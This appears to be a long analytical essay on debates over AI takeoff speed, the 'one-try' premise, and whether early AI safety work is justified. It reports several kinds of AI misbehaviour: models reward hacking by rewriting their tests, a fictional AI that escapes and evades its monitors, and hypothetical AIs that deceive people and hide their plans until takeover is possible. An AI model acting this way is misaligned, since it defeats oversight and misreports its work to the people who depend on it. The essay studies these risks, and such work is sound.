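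Hanson has kept to his position. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he said that people should usually wait until problems "show themselves in a substantial form", unless they have some unusual early opportunity to influence events. Hanson (2022) wrote in *Why not wait on AI risk?* that others in the debate seemed not to have engaged with him for years. A forum post, *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, quotes him comparing concerns about AI with older concerns about admitting too many immigrants or letting the young question tradition too freely.

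### The replies

The cryptographer Wei Dai drafted a reply in August 2017 and later published it as *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*. He listed four reasons for urgency that do not require foom. One was that property rights might not protect people from far more capable AI. The discussion below the post, which Hanson joined, was mainly about when to start work.

Hanson argued there that solving problems is "mostly a matter of total resources devoted, not time devoted." If signs of trouble appeared, society could fund a large push then, when it would have more money and know more about the problem. Savings that earn 5 percent a year above inflation, for example, grow by about 63 percent in ten years.

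Several people replied that alignment research may not work like this. One compared it to discovering general relativity, where fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein and fifty Einsteins would not have finished fifty times as fast. Another participant agreed and believed this was the most common view at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. But someone else pointed out that separate teams can each look for the same breakthrough. If the problem is more like inventing public-key encryption than landing on the Moon, doubling the number of teams might roughly double the chance that one of them succeeds.

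Dai also doubted that saving money would help, because a funder who waits for a clear warning will find that everyone else has started to fund the field too, while qualified researchers are still scarce. Keeping researchers out of alignment now would not make more of them available later either. Hanson answered that if nobody can move money or talent from one use to another, there is nothing to debate. That misses part of Dai's point, since Dai objected only to the idea that money and talent could be saved for later, and people could still move both to other causes now.

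Dai and Hanson also disagreed about whether the warning had already come. Dai mentioned Christiano, who doubted foom but thought alignment was urgent, and quoted an interview in which Christiano gave a 15 percent chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and a 35 percent chance within twenty. Hanson called these "crazy extreme predictions" and said he would happily bet against them, because automation had displaced jobs at a fairly steady pace for at least a century. He accepted that a few people should keep track of the problem so that they could alert everyone else. But he added that researchers in most fields ask for more money for their own field, so the public should not simply believe them.

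Dai admitted he knew of no really good argument that human-level AI would arrive within a few decades, and said most people relied on intuition or surveys. So Hanson had a reasonable case for waiting at the time. His statement that such AI "isn't remotely close" is much harder to defend in 2026, when AI leads part of the research at a major AI company. Because the signs have become stronger, the argument for having a few people watch for them now supports a much larger effort.

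### A lead-time example

Suppose alignment research needs ten years, the takeoff lasts six months, and a clear warning comes one year before it starts. A society that waits for the warning has a year and a half until the takeoff ends, which is enough for 15 percent of the work. To finish in time, it has to start eight and a half years before the warning, when nothing seems wrong.

Now suppose the takeoff lasts fifteen years. The warning comes sixteen years before the end, so the society could wait six years after the warning and still finish. Hanson's advice to wait would then be sensible.

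But the end of the takeoff may be too late a deadline, because AI may be able to do permanent harm well before it reaches full ability. The table shows how the latest possible start changes with the deadline.

| Length of takeoff | Research must be ready by | Time left at the warning | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | end of takeoff | 1.5 years | 8.5 years before the warning |
| 15 years | end of takeoff | 16 years | 6 years after the warning |
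| 15 years | 5 years into takeoff | 6 years | 4 years before the warning |
| either | start of takeoff | 1 year | 9 years before the warning |

If the research has to be ready when the takeoff begins, the length of the takeoff makes no difference. The important period is between a warning that people act on and the first failure that nobody can undo. A commenter on Dai's post similarly argued that waiting can make sense even when change is fast, as long as people get enough warning and can move resources quickly. If governments spend the first three years arguing about what a warning means, the six-month takeoff will be over before they agree, while the fifteen-year one will have twelve years left.

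The example also assumes that extra people cannot speed up the research. Suppose instead that the research would take 100 researchers ten years. To finish in the year and a half after the warning, the field would have to work 6.7 times as fast. If its speed grows in proportion to its size, about 670 researchers would be enough, and waiting might be reasonable. If the field needs four times as many people to go twice as fast, it would take about 4,400, and a year and a half is hardly long enough to train them. One participant in the discussion guessed that a software team's output grows only with the logarithm of the number of programmers. If research followed the same rule, the field would need more than 20 trillion people.

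AI itself could do much of the alignment research. If a takeoff made all research 20 times as fast, six months would produce ten years' worth of alignment research. This is the most serious objection to the claim that the research takes longer than the takeoff. But alignment research would have to speed up as much as the rest of AI research, and people would have to check ten years of results in six months. They would also be relying on systems whose alignment was still in doubt. Research done before the takeoff could at least give them better ways to check the results.

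The value of early safety research depends less sharply on the probability of foom than Hanson's title suggests. One comment argued that if foom and a gradual takeoff are equally likely, people should prepare for foom first, because a gradual takeoff would attract perhaps ten times as much funding later. The same reasoning applies at lower odds. If an extra researcher is worth a tenth as much in a field ten times as large, preparing for either scenario has the same expected value when the probability of foom is one in eleven, or about 9 percent. If early research helps in both cases, cutting the probability of foom from 50 percent to 1 percent makes the research about a fifth as valuable. This agrees with Hanson's view that a low probability greatly reduces the value of early work, though some value remains.

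### Preparing for designs nobody has seen

Early research is useful only if it applies to the systems that people eventually build. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson's argument that people learn to control things mainly through experience with working examples. He wrote that someone in 1500 could have done little to work out how to control twentieth-century weapons or organisations. He would rather save most of the resources for later or improve control of the organisations that already exist. The reply accepts the comparison as valid but denies that it fits the present situation with AI.

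This argument is in tension with Hanson's 2017 post. If early researchers are as helpless as people in 1500, their work would not be worthwhile even if foom were certain. Hanson could answer that foom would leave no chance to learn from working examples, so inefficient early research would be the only kind available. That reply is fair, but it makes early research a last resort with little promise.

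Early safety work has a mixed record. Some research designed for the self-rewriting program Yudkowsky imagined is of little use for neural networks. But in 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on human judgments of its behaviour, and OpenAI used a version of it in ChatGPT five years later. The method does not solve alignment for superintelligence, and its inventors already knew they were dealing with neural networks. Still, the example shows that safety researchers can prepare several years ahead once they know the general type of system.

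Dai answered Hanson that some of the problems are philosophical and do not depend on the machine's design. Even if human-level AI were a century away, he thought, the safest approaches might take that long to work out, and starting with only ten years of warning would be hopeless. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much and expected useful work to begin once people could see what form the systems took. Dai asked why the two kinds of work could not complement each other. They can, but philosophical work that takes a century would finish too late if AI companies reach superintelligence in a few years.

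If large neural networks lead to superintelligence, people can now study early versions of the technology, and the comparison with 1500 no longer applies. But in that case much of the lead time has already gone. If superintelligence comes from a design that nobody has yet invented, as *Foom & Doom 1* predicts, preparing for it is about as hard as ever.

### Three meanings of "movement"

People who say that foom justifies a safety movement may be arguing for an early start by some researchers, a separate community with its own funding, or a public campaign to halt AI development. Each of these conclusions depends on different premises.

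The case for early safety research assumes only that the research would take longer than the time between a warning and an irreversible failure, and that people can do something useful in advance. It does not depend on one AI system outgrowing the rest, and the researchers could all work for AI companies.

A separate safety community makes sense only if companies and governments would do too little. A local takeoff gives one reason to expect this. If one company's failure can kill everyone, the company's own loss is a tiny part of the damage, so its owners have far too little incentive to prevent it. A gradual takeoff could have the same effect if the harm spread widely enough. A commenter on Hanson's 2017 post argued that whoever loses control of an AI directly loses value, so this is not a case of one party's carelessness harming everybody. That is true if a failure ruins only the company.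 Whether companies and regulators actually respond late has to be judged from their record.

Supporters of a campaign for a halt must also believe that the research will not be ready in time, that a pause would let it catch up, and that governments could enforce one. Their position is in tension with the premise that institutions act only after visible harm. If that were strictly true, a campaign before the harm would fail, so they must believe that argument and public alarm can sometimes move institutions to act before a disaster.

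Foom also makes a halt harder to enforce. Governments can watch a few companies that need enormous numbers of chips, but they would struggle to stop a small team that needs only a modest cluster and one good idea. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this small-team version of foom in 2008.

The Singularity Institute engaged in all three kinds of activity over its history. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI, its purpose was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded MIRI, says the mission from the start was to help humanity prepare for such AI. MIRI's own account is more believable because it is less flattering to MIRI.

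At the time, Yudkowsky thought that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it. He later decided this was a serious mistake, and by about 2005 the institute was concentrating on risk. He still believed in foom, but he had changed his mind about what a superintelligence would want, so he now saw foom as a reason for caution rather than hurry.

For several years, the institute mostly tried to explain the danger through public writing and an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which ran from 2006 to 2012. It became MIRI in 2013 and turned to technical research, most of it highly theoretical. By 2024, its leaders had made policy and public communication their priority. MIRI now says that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency" and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until someone solves alignment. It argues that research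 is not on track to finish before companies build smarter-than-human AI, which could be true whether takeoff is gradual or sudden.

### Did the movement help start the race?

Critics say that people who warned about superintelligence persuaded others to build it. The best-known version of this charge came from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, who wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate general AI. Altman credited him with interesting many people in general AI, helping DeepMind get funding when few took the idea seriously, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

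The investor Peter Thiel helped start the Singularity Summit. DeepMind's founders sought him out there in 2010, and he became one of their first backers. OpenAI's founders started their company in 2015 partly because they feared that Google, which had bought DeepMind, would control advanced AI alone. Several OpenAI employees later left to found Anthropic, in large part over concerns about safety. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic now compete with one another.

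The argument for early safety work also gives people a reason to race. If takeoff is local and nobody can undo a failure, whoever builds superintelligence first decides what happens to everyone, and careful people may conclude that they should be first. The Singularity Institute once hoped to build a safe superintelligence itself for this reason. Belief in foom makes this conclusion especially tempting because coming second would be worthless.

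It is much harder to say how much difference the movement made. Neural networks improved because of cheaper chips, more data and technical advances that owed little to people worried about superintelligence. Once these systems became useful, large companies had strong commercial reasons to invest in them. Altman also had reasons to enjoy the irony, since he was speaking about one of his company's sharpest critics. The movement probably brought the race forward and influenced who leads it, but a race would very likely have happened without it, possibly among companies with less interest in safety.

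The charge is strongest against public persuasion and founding new AI companies, and much weaker against theoretical work on alignment, which attracted few investors. A movement that starts safety research ten years sooner but brings the takeoff forward by four years still gains six years of research. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much a small field can achieve in its first years, before it has working systems to study.

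### The argument without a single winner

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, restate the case for early preparation without assuming that one project outgrows the rest of the world. They expect that once AI can do the work of human researchers, it will produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while they estimate that the effective labour of AI systems grows more than twentyfold a year. They argue that even if AI improved at half its recent rate, AI research effort could overtake that of all human researchers and then grow another millionfold within ten years.

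People and institutions would not speed up as much as technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. They compare living through such a period to being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day while technology advances at the normal rate. Fixed procedures slow institutions further. In the United States, a key meeting on emergency approval of a COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly because the law requires 15 days' public notice.

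This version keeps the premises that institutions respond late and that preparation takes a long time. It replaces a sudden takeoff with a decade of very rapid change, and permanent failure with a series of decisions that are hard to reverse. Besides AI takeover, MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider new weapons, dictatorships that use AI to keep power, the treatment of AI systems that may deserve moral consideration, and competition for resources in space.

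They take seriously the objection that people need only solve alignment and can leave everything else to an aligned superintelligence. They think this is right for some tasks. Searching for new drugs by hand today has limited value if AI will soon do it far better, and preparing in detail for nanotechnology can probably wait. But a small group might use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country. That group would then control the later superintelligence, and nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

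Other opportunities disappear once the outcome is known. The United States and China could agree now that whichever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that each side would rather have a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources than a 20 percent chance of all of it. Once one side has won, it has no reason to sign. AI researchers could likewise refuse together to work for reckless companies, but they lose this influence when AI can do their jobs.

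These examples are stronger than the general claim about speed because they depend on the order of events, not on whether a century of progress takes five years or fifteen. The obvious weakness of the agreement between the United States and China is that neither side can easily be sure a victorious rival would keep its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that credible commitments would be very difficult, and suggest that AI might help to make them.

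They also answer Hanson's preference for waiting, arguing that by the time people are certain an intelligence explosion is coming, it will be too late to prepare, much as it is too late to buy home insurance once there is smoke in the kitchen. They say that much of the preparation costs little if the explosion never happens. For instance, governments can train officials to use AI, and companies can promise stricter safeguards that take effect only if a test reveals a dangerous ability. The insurance argument works well for cheap measures like these, but it gives much less support to a halt, which would be very expensive if the danger turned out to be small.

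On Hanson's worry about unknown designs, MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that nobody in 1925 could have foreseen most of the next century's problems. They therefore favour measures that improve decisions in general, along with a few that seem useful in almost any future. One proposal is to agree in advance on a sign that the explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Anthropic has estimated how much of its research Claude leads, which suggests that companies could at least try to measure this.

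Their most surprising suggestion is that starting the explosion sooner might make it safer. Faster progress in algorithms now would leave less room for improvement later, so the most rapid phase might be shorter and the whole process more spread out. This is almost the opposite of MIRI's advice, and it could leave researchers less time to prepare. If the takeoff starts two years earlier, it must last at least two years longer to give them as much time before it ends. If the research has to be ready when the takeoff begins, they lose two years.

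## Whether there is only one chance to get it right

Starting safety research before any visible harm makes most sense if humanity could not recover from the first serious failure. The *one-try premise* is the claim that it could not, so the first AI able to take over the world must already be aligned. This premise is central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published in September 2025. They argue that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would pursue goals nobody intended and kill everyone in the process, so governments should stop companies from building one.

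Reviewers argued about whether this case depends on foom. Much of the argument conflates two questions: whether people can repeat the final test if they fail it, and whether they can learn enough from earlier tests to pass it. The answers can differ. A first-time parachutist whose parachute fails gets no second attempt, but first jumps are fairly safe because other people have learned from many thousands of earlier jumps.

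### Collier's objection

According to the book, "humanity only gets one shot at the real test." Clara Collier objected in her *Asterisk* magazine review, *More Was Possible* (2025), that this makes failure certain only if today's AI is so unlike the dangerous kind that people can learn nothing from studying it. She thought people would have more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. She complained that the book spends two sentences on fast takeoff and never defends the idea.

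Yudkowsky responded to an early version of the review by saying that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff. Collier disagreed. She found it very hard to believe that disaster is certain, or that every attempt to prevent it must fail, unless there is "some radical discontinuity".

She also thought the book used evidence selectively. It cites Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage, as an example of AI turning out in ways nobody intended. But it does not mention that companies have since made such open hostility very rare. Collier accepted that a fix for a small model from 2023 might not work on a far more capable one. Her complaint is fair, though a fix is somewhat weaker evidence than a failure, since one failure is enough to prove that something can go wrong and a fix has only been shown to work under the conditions people have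 tried so far.

### Harms's reply

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, answered Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). Like Yudkowsky, he thinks an intelligence explosion is at least somewhat likely, but he said one of the most useful things he learned from the book was that the core argument does not require one.

Harms compared superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have discovered too late for more than one attempt to deflect it. Engineers can draw on extensive knowledge of spacecraft, but they still get only one attempt because a miss would kill everyone.

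He also denied that MIRI considers current alignment research irrelevant. In his view, the research is insufficient because the problem is very hard and people will not be able to learn from many of the failures that matter most. He agreed that a slow takeoff would help, but only if the work people do one day is still useful the next.

Harms tried to put Collier's case as strongly as he could. Perhaps people would practise on weaker AI, fail often, and become skilled enough to succeed with the dangerous kind, much as a video-game player fights easy enemies before the hardest one. He thought there was some truth in this, but practising on an easier problem is not a second attempt at the hard one. If a weak AI tries to take over and fails, people learn something, but they still have no experience of an AI strong enough to succeed.

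Harms is right that there is only one chance, but almost by definition, because he describes the system that must not be built as a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. We can't infer from this description when a system that capable will exist or how likely it is to be misaligned.

### What Collier gave up and what she kept

In a comment below Harms's post, Collier withdrew her claim that the book's argument depends on foom. She explained that she had tried several finer distinctions in her drafts and then chosen the most extreme wording, which was inaccurate. She still believed that the argument depends on a large discontinuity between the first general AI and earlier systems.

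Her new argument was that takeover is "a two-place function" that depends on both the AI and the world it faces, so no particular IQ is enough. An AI might design a biological weapon, for instance, but lack the data to be sure it would work, and biologists had told her that such projects need many slow experiments. She expected a very wide range of ability in which AI surpasses human experts but cannot defeat humanity by itself. The outcome in that range would depend on how people respond, both on their own and with other AI systems.

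This is her best point, but there is still a threshold, even if it can move. Better defences raise the level of ability an AI needs to take over. That level falls if companies let AI run more factories, laboratories and computer networks, so a model no cleverer than the last one could become able to take over because people had given it control of more things.

Collier thought there was a strong argument that gradual progress might keep everyone safe, though she was not predicting that it would. The book claims instead that all present plans must fail. Harms agreed that the book does not prove that disaster is certain, but added that it is hard to know how good alignment research will be when someone first builds a superintelligence. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about how easily a superintelligence could take over.

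### Whether the book's story contains a jump

Harms and Collier disagreed about the book's fictional scenario, in which a company called Galvanic lets its new model, Sable, think for sixteen hours overnight, and Sable forms a plan to escape. Harms pointed out that the intelligence explosion comes only after the AI has taken control of the planet, and that Yudkowsky and Soares planned it this way to show their argument did not need one. Collier replied that Sable "quite literally wakes up overnight" with a new ability and desire to break out.

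Another participant thought she had misread the story. Galvanic's engineers build three technical advances into Sable before the run, which he compared to the changes between GPT-4 and its successors, and earlier models in the story have already thought about avoiding retraining. But Sable is the first to find a plan that works. During the run, its thoughts also develop into something like a new language, and the company's monitoring tools fail. So the story contains a jump in the AI's behaviour and in how well people can supervise it, though it does not contain foom.

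### Fixing errors after release

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett, also commenting on Harms's post, thought foom matters to the argument because it would make one company's mistakes permanent, leaving only one attempt. Without foom, Barnett expected control to pass to AI gradually, through many systems, none of them decisive. Companies could then release an imperfect model, see what went wrong, and fix it in the next one, as they did after Sydney.

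Barnett compared this to genetic engineering. If the technology keeps improving, engineered people will eventually surpass everyone else in every measurable way, but nobody will ever build "the superhuman". Each generation will be somewhat more capable than the last and will gain wealth and political office by ordinary means. Barnett granted that such people could at some point seize power together, but he did not think this was the most likely outcome.

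One reply clarified that, under the premise, people get a single chance at a "sufficiently critical try", meaning a system powerful enough that they lose control if it is misaligned. Someone can reject the premise by arguing that no such try will ever happen because people can contain every failure, or accept it and argue that by then people will have better institutions and much more research to rely on, including research done by AI. Barnett rejected the premise.

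Barnett's argument works well for a chatbot that insults its users, but less well once AI runs much of the world, because replacing a faulty version requires that people can still withdraw it. In his scenario, AI steadily gains control, so people's power to correct it must shrink unless they take care to keep it. They could lose that power even if no single release caused the loss.

Another participant made a similar point about economics, that correction may cost more the longer it is delayed. Five years earlier, little of the stock market's value had depended on AI. By the time of the discussion, someone estimated the share at more than 10 percent of the S&P 500, the index of large American companies, and people were citing the likely crash as an argument against a ban.

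Having many AI systems of similar ability does not clearly help either. The book considers thousands of them, all waiting for a day when a change of strategy would succeed. Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that several competing systems increase the danger, since competition leaves companies less time and money for safety. Rival systems could still expose or contain a badly behaved one, but only if they do not gain more by helping it.

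### MacAskill's criticism

MacAskill was also disappointed by the book. In his review, quoted on the website CPAML, he wrote that it relied on "an implicit assumption of a future discontinuity in AI progress" and confused misalignment with catastrophic misalignment. An AI can have somewhat wrong goals without wanting to overthrow anyone. A risk-averse AI, for example, might prefer a safe payment to a dangerous bid for power.

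MacAskill thought Yudkowsky and Soares had skipped the most important period, between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. During that period, people would first align or control a system slightly below human level, use it to help with the next, and continue upwards with more help at each step, so they would not have to align a superintelligence alone. They would also learn much more about what the first superintelligence would be like. He therefore rejected the view that a gradual approach has little value just because the last step still allows no failure.

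Mowshowitz correctly replied that including a mild jump in a story does not make the argument depend on jumps. He added that even what people now call slow progress effectively gives humanity one shot, with many clear warnings beforehand. Those warnings would not guarantee that anyone acts.

Rob Bensinger, who works in communications at MIRI, gave the more substantial reply. He imagined a ruler who thinks his general can never stage a coup because the general receives only one new soldier a day. The army grows gradually, but at some point it is large enough for a coup, and tests of the general's loyalty before then do not reliably predict what he will do afterward. Bensinger also doubted that AI could do the alignment research for people. He thought a system too weak to detect that its goals differ from people's is probably too weak to solve the problem, and a stronger one may not try.

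Like Yudkowsky's reactor, the army grows smoothly and still crosses a threshold. But this does not show that the general is disloyal, or that nobody can find out what he thinks. MacAskill asked in response how anyone could be confident that all the work people might do would be insufficient, even if AI helped and they gained extra time by controlling or bargaining with early systems. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research reacted similarly in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. He thought the first two parts of the book were the best general introduction to the danger, but they did not persuade him of the book's thesis.

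The development of AI so far gives MacAskill some support. In a response to Collier that Mowshowitz quotes, Jeffrey Ladish said Yudkowsky had been quite wrong to expect AI to pass quickly from the level of a village idiot to Einstein's, so people might be able to use AI that is not yet strongly superhuman for alignment research. Mowshowitz called the extra time a major source of hope, though he expected it to last years rather than decades.

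### Ten models

The two questions can have different answers. Suppose a company builds ten models, each slightly more capable than the last. Models 1 to 9 are too weak to take over the world, so if one of them has dangerous goals, the company can switch it off, study it and try again. Model 10 can take over. Model 1 has a 50 percent chance of having dangerous goals. The table shows how likely later models are to have dangerous goals under four assumptions about what the company learns.

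| What the company learns | Model 1 | Model 5 | Model 9 | Model 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's lessons halve the risk in the next | 50% | 3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Each model's lessons cut the risk by a twentieth | 50% | 41% | 33% | 32% |
| No lessons carry over | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Lessons halve the risk until takeover is possible, then fail | 50% | 3% | 0.2% | 50% |

In every row, the company gets one attempt at model 10 and capability rises by the same small amount each time, but the risk at that attempt ranges from one in a thousand to one in two. The fact that nobody can repeat the final test is therefore very weak evidence about whether people will pass it.

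The last row describes Bensinger's general. The company sees its record improve over nine models and has no reason for alarm, because the only change is that model 10 could win. According to Harms, one reason this might happen is that an AI clearly too weak to take over gains nothing by planning to, so it may never develop the habit. The first dangerous AI could then also be the first to scheme seriously. He called this a hard question and said his argument did not depend on the answer.

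A small chance of the situation in the last row matters more than further improvement in the others. If the company is 90 percent sure that its lessons will still apply to model 10, and the risk is 50 percent if they don't, the overall risk is about 5 percent. Almost all of that comes from the 10 percent chance that the lessons fail. Nine good results would not reduce it much, since they would be expected whether or not the lessons apply to model 10.

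The company could test for this directly by making a weaker model believe that it has a chance to take over. MacAskill's case relies partly on such testing, because developers can place a model in many more situations than it will ever meet in ordinary use. But the most capable models are also the most likely to notice that a test is not real.

The example also fits Collier's point about takeover, since the threshold need not be at model 10. If it were at model 4, the company would have learned from only three models, and the risk would be 6 percent even in the most favourable row. If defences improved by one step with every model, no model would ever reach the threshold, and nobody would have to take the final test. Barnett's expectation that people can always correct errors requires defences to keep up in roughly this way.

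The phrase "one try" is also slightly misleading, since model 11 and its competitors will be able to take over too, and people would need to succeed many times without a single failure. If twenty such models each carried an independent 1 percent risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 18 percent. An aligned model 10 might lower that by helping to align or restrain the others, which is one reason to care so much about the first model able to take over.

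### Whether lessons carry over now

Existing AI gives mixed evidence about which row is closest to reality. Collier thought most bad behaviour came either from problems that companies later solved or from the companies' own incentives, such as the wish to make a chatbot engaging. People discussing the post offered a harder case, *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, for example by rewriting the tests meant to check its code. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 all did this to a serious degree. The companies knew before release but could not fix the problem in time, although it had lessened by autumn 2025.

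So lessons did carry over, but slowly and incompletely. Companies often don't understand why their fixes worked, which makes it hard to judge whether the fixes would survive a change of circumstances. One example, from a MIRI employee, is the common explanation that chatbots flatter their users because people reward flattery when they rate answers. When Sharma and colleagues tested this in 2023, selecting answers that a model of human preferences scored highly increased only one of three kinds of flattery, and further training increased two. Flattery was also substantial before that training began. The explanation may be partly right, but it is a weak basis for predicting how a far more capable system would behave.

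These examples can't rule out the last row of the table, because no existing model has been able to take over the world. But they do count against the row in which nothing carries over.

### What each version of the premise needs

The claim that nobody can repeat the final test assumes only that some AI, or a group of AIs acting together, will become able to take permanent control. It doesn't require a sudden takeoff or a jump in behaviour, and Harms is right that AI could gain this ability after decades of smooth progress. To deny the claim, one has to argue, as Barnett does, that people will stay able to correct AI at every stage.

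The claim that success with weaker systems will give false comfort depends on a jump in behaviour. This could happen even if capability rises smoothly and the AI never improves itself. Either the AI's conduct would have to change once takeover becomes possible, or its way of thinking would have to change enough to defeat the tools people use to supervise it. Collier's revised objection is strongest here, because the book treats this change as certain, though it may not occur.

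Only the claim that people will have no time to learn depends on a sudden takeoff. Suppose the company needs three months to understand a failure. If it builds a new model every week, it finishes model 10 in the tenth week, before it has learned anything from model 1, and the risk is still 50 percent. With six months between models, it can use what it learns from each model in building the next. Foom therefore makes the final test much harder to pass, even if everything people could have learned from the weaker models would have applied.

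If alignment were hard enough, Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would need neither the jump nor the sudden takeoff. The second row of the table shows this case, which Harms's word "insufficient" describes. Every lesson carries over, and the risk at model 10 is still 32 percent. But this version of the argument depends on how fast people learn, which nobody has measured for systems anywhere near this powerful, so it is a much better reason for serious worry than for the book's near-certainty.

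## Whether gradual progress would make a separate movement unnecessary

A sudden, local takeoff could be a good reason for a safety movement without being the only one. Hanson's 2017 post also makes the stronger claim that little else would justify early work on AI risk. On this view, if no AI system suddenly outgrows everyone else, ordinary engineering, markets and law will handle AI risk well enough, and a separate movement will add almost nothing.

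Gradual progress would make a separate movement unnecessary only if people noticed each serious problem while they could still fix it, and if someone had a reason to pay for the fix. Gradual progress gives people more time to notice problems, but it does much less to make anyone pay to fix them.

### Fixing problems as they appear

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student in AI safety at Berkeley, gave one of the most optimistic estimates in the field. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he put the chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people at roughly 90 percent, even without further effort from those who worry about the long-term future. He was imagining that the AI safety field vanished, but that its past work and conscientious researchers in the rest of AI remained. He worried that 90 percent was overconfident, but it felt about right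 to him.

His main reason was that gradual progress lets developers correct AI systems while people are using them. He expected AI to fail in minor ways before it failed in ways that could kill everyone, and he thought researchers would fix the causes of the minor failures instead of patching over the symptoms. He gave the example of fairness, which researchers studied extensively once someone noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly. He thought companies were right to keep using the systems in the meantime because the benefits outweighed the harm.

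Shah thought that extinction would almost certainly involve deception, since people would switch off an AI that openly worked against them. He would be very surprised if no earlier AI had tried to deceive people and failed. He also expected AI to become easier to understand as it became more capable. The image classifiers of the time relied on strange categories, such as one for "lemon tennis balls", but he thought concepts like cause, object and deception should be as useful to a system that deals with the whole world as they are to people. Researchers might find the part of a network that recognises deception. He called this an intuition and hoped to work out an argument for it.

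Finally, he doubted the usual picture of an AI as a general intelligence with a separate goal plugged into it. Trained networks seemed to him more like people, with a jumble of habits that point roughly in one direction. This made him less confident in the standard arguments for danger, but he did not think it showed that AI would be safe.

Shah's estimate depended most on takeoff speed. If AI went from below human level to far beyond it within a week, he put the risk of doom at 70 percent or more, though he trusted this number even less than his overall estimate. If the overall risk is 10 percent and foom carries a 70 percent risk, the probability of foom can't be above about 14 percent. If that probability is 5 percent, foom contributes 3.5 percentage points of the overall risk, and gradual takeoffs contribute the other 6.5. Shah did not give a probability for foom, but most of the danger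 he saw may well have come from gradual takeoffs.

A 10 percent chance of extinction is also very large. With eight billion people alive, cutting it to 9.9 percent would save eight million lives on average. Shah's estimate supports the view that things will probably go well, but more safety work could still add a lot.

In *Rohin Shah on DeepMind and Trying to Fairly Hear Out Both AI Doomers and Doubters*, a later interview, Shah said that some colleagues at DeepMind had become more receptive to arguments about risk as general AI came to seem closer. This fits Christiano's earlier view, reported by Bergal (2019), that people who were not yet worried might become worried when AI approached human level. The change among Shah's colleagues is some evidence that ordinary researchers respond to danger, but it does not show what would happen if the safety field vanished, because people from that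 field, including Shah, had been making the arguments for years.

Employees who find a fault in their company's product usually have good reason to fix it. They have less reason to spend a year checking whether the fix would still work in a far more capable system, especially one that a competitor might build. Independent researchers can do that work. If Shah is right about AI developers, this contribution is modest, but it could still matter a lot because the stakes are so high.

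### Making near misses expensive

Although Hanson preferred to wait, he proposed a special liability rule for foom-like events in *Foom Liability* (2023), partly in response to calls for a pause in AI development. He wanted a policy that would help greatly if the risk was high and impose little burden if it was low, so that people could support it without agreeing on the odds.

He reasoned that for every catastrophe of this kind there should be many near misses. For example, an AI might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape its owners but not be capable enough to do lasting damage. Companies that had to pay heavily for near misses would take more care to avoid them, which would also make a catastrophe less likely.

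In most car accidents, drivers owe damages only if they were careless. People who use dynamite or keep tigers face *strict liability*, which means that they pay for any harm however careful they were. Hanson wanted to apply strict liability to AI and add a penalty that grows as an accident comes to resemble foom:

D = (M + H) × F^N

D is what the owner owes and H is the harm to the victims. Lawmakers would choose M, a fixed amount above zero, and F, a multiplier above 1. N is the number of the following conditions that contributed to the harm:

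- The AI was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its values changed greatly.
- It fought its owners for control of itself.
- It stole property from others.
- Its owners were negligent in monitoring it.

Suppose M is $10 million, F is 2, and an AI does $50 million of harm. The owner owes $60 million if none of the conditions applies, $960 million if four apply, and about $15 billion if all eight do. Since that could be more than the owner has, Hanson would also require insurance.

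Yudkowsky, who agrees with Hanson about very little on this subject, said he could see the rule "actually helping" if governments enforced it worldwide. One reader wrote on the forum LessWrong, in a post also called *Foom Liability*, that the proposal had at first looked like a near-total ban on general AI. On reflection, the reader preferred it to any likely pause and suggested requiring the most ambitious companies to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage, which would give whoever had to pay a strong reason to study the risks.

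The proposal is a serious alternative to a movement because it gives insurers a financial interest in a danger that companies might ignore. However, it works only if near misses happen and somebody can prove what caused them. An AI that behaves well until it can win would leave insurers with no accidents to base prices on. Courts would also need a way to tell whether an AI had deceived someone intentionally or changed its values, and finding one is an open research problem.

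Somebody also has to persuade governments to pass such a law before the worst accidents happen, and neither AI companies nor their insurers have much reason to lobby for it. A safety movement could do that and develop the tests that courts would need. If the law worked, insurers would pay for much of the testing, and the movement would have less to do. Hanson thinks foom is unlikely, but his proposal is itself early work on AI risk.

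### AI as a normal technology

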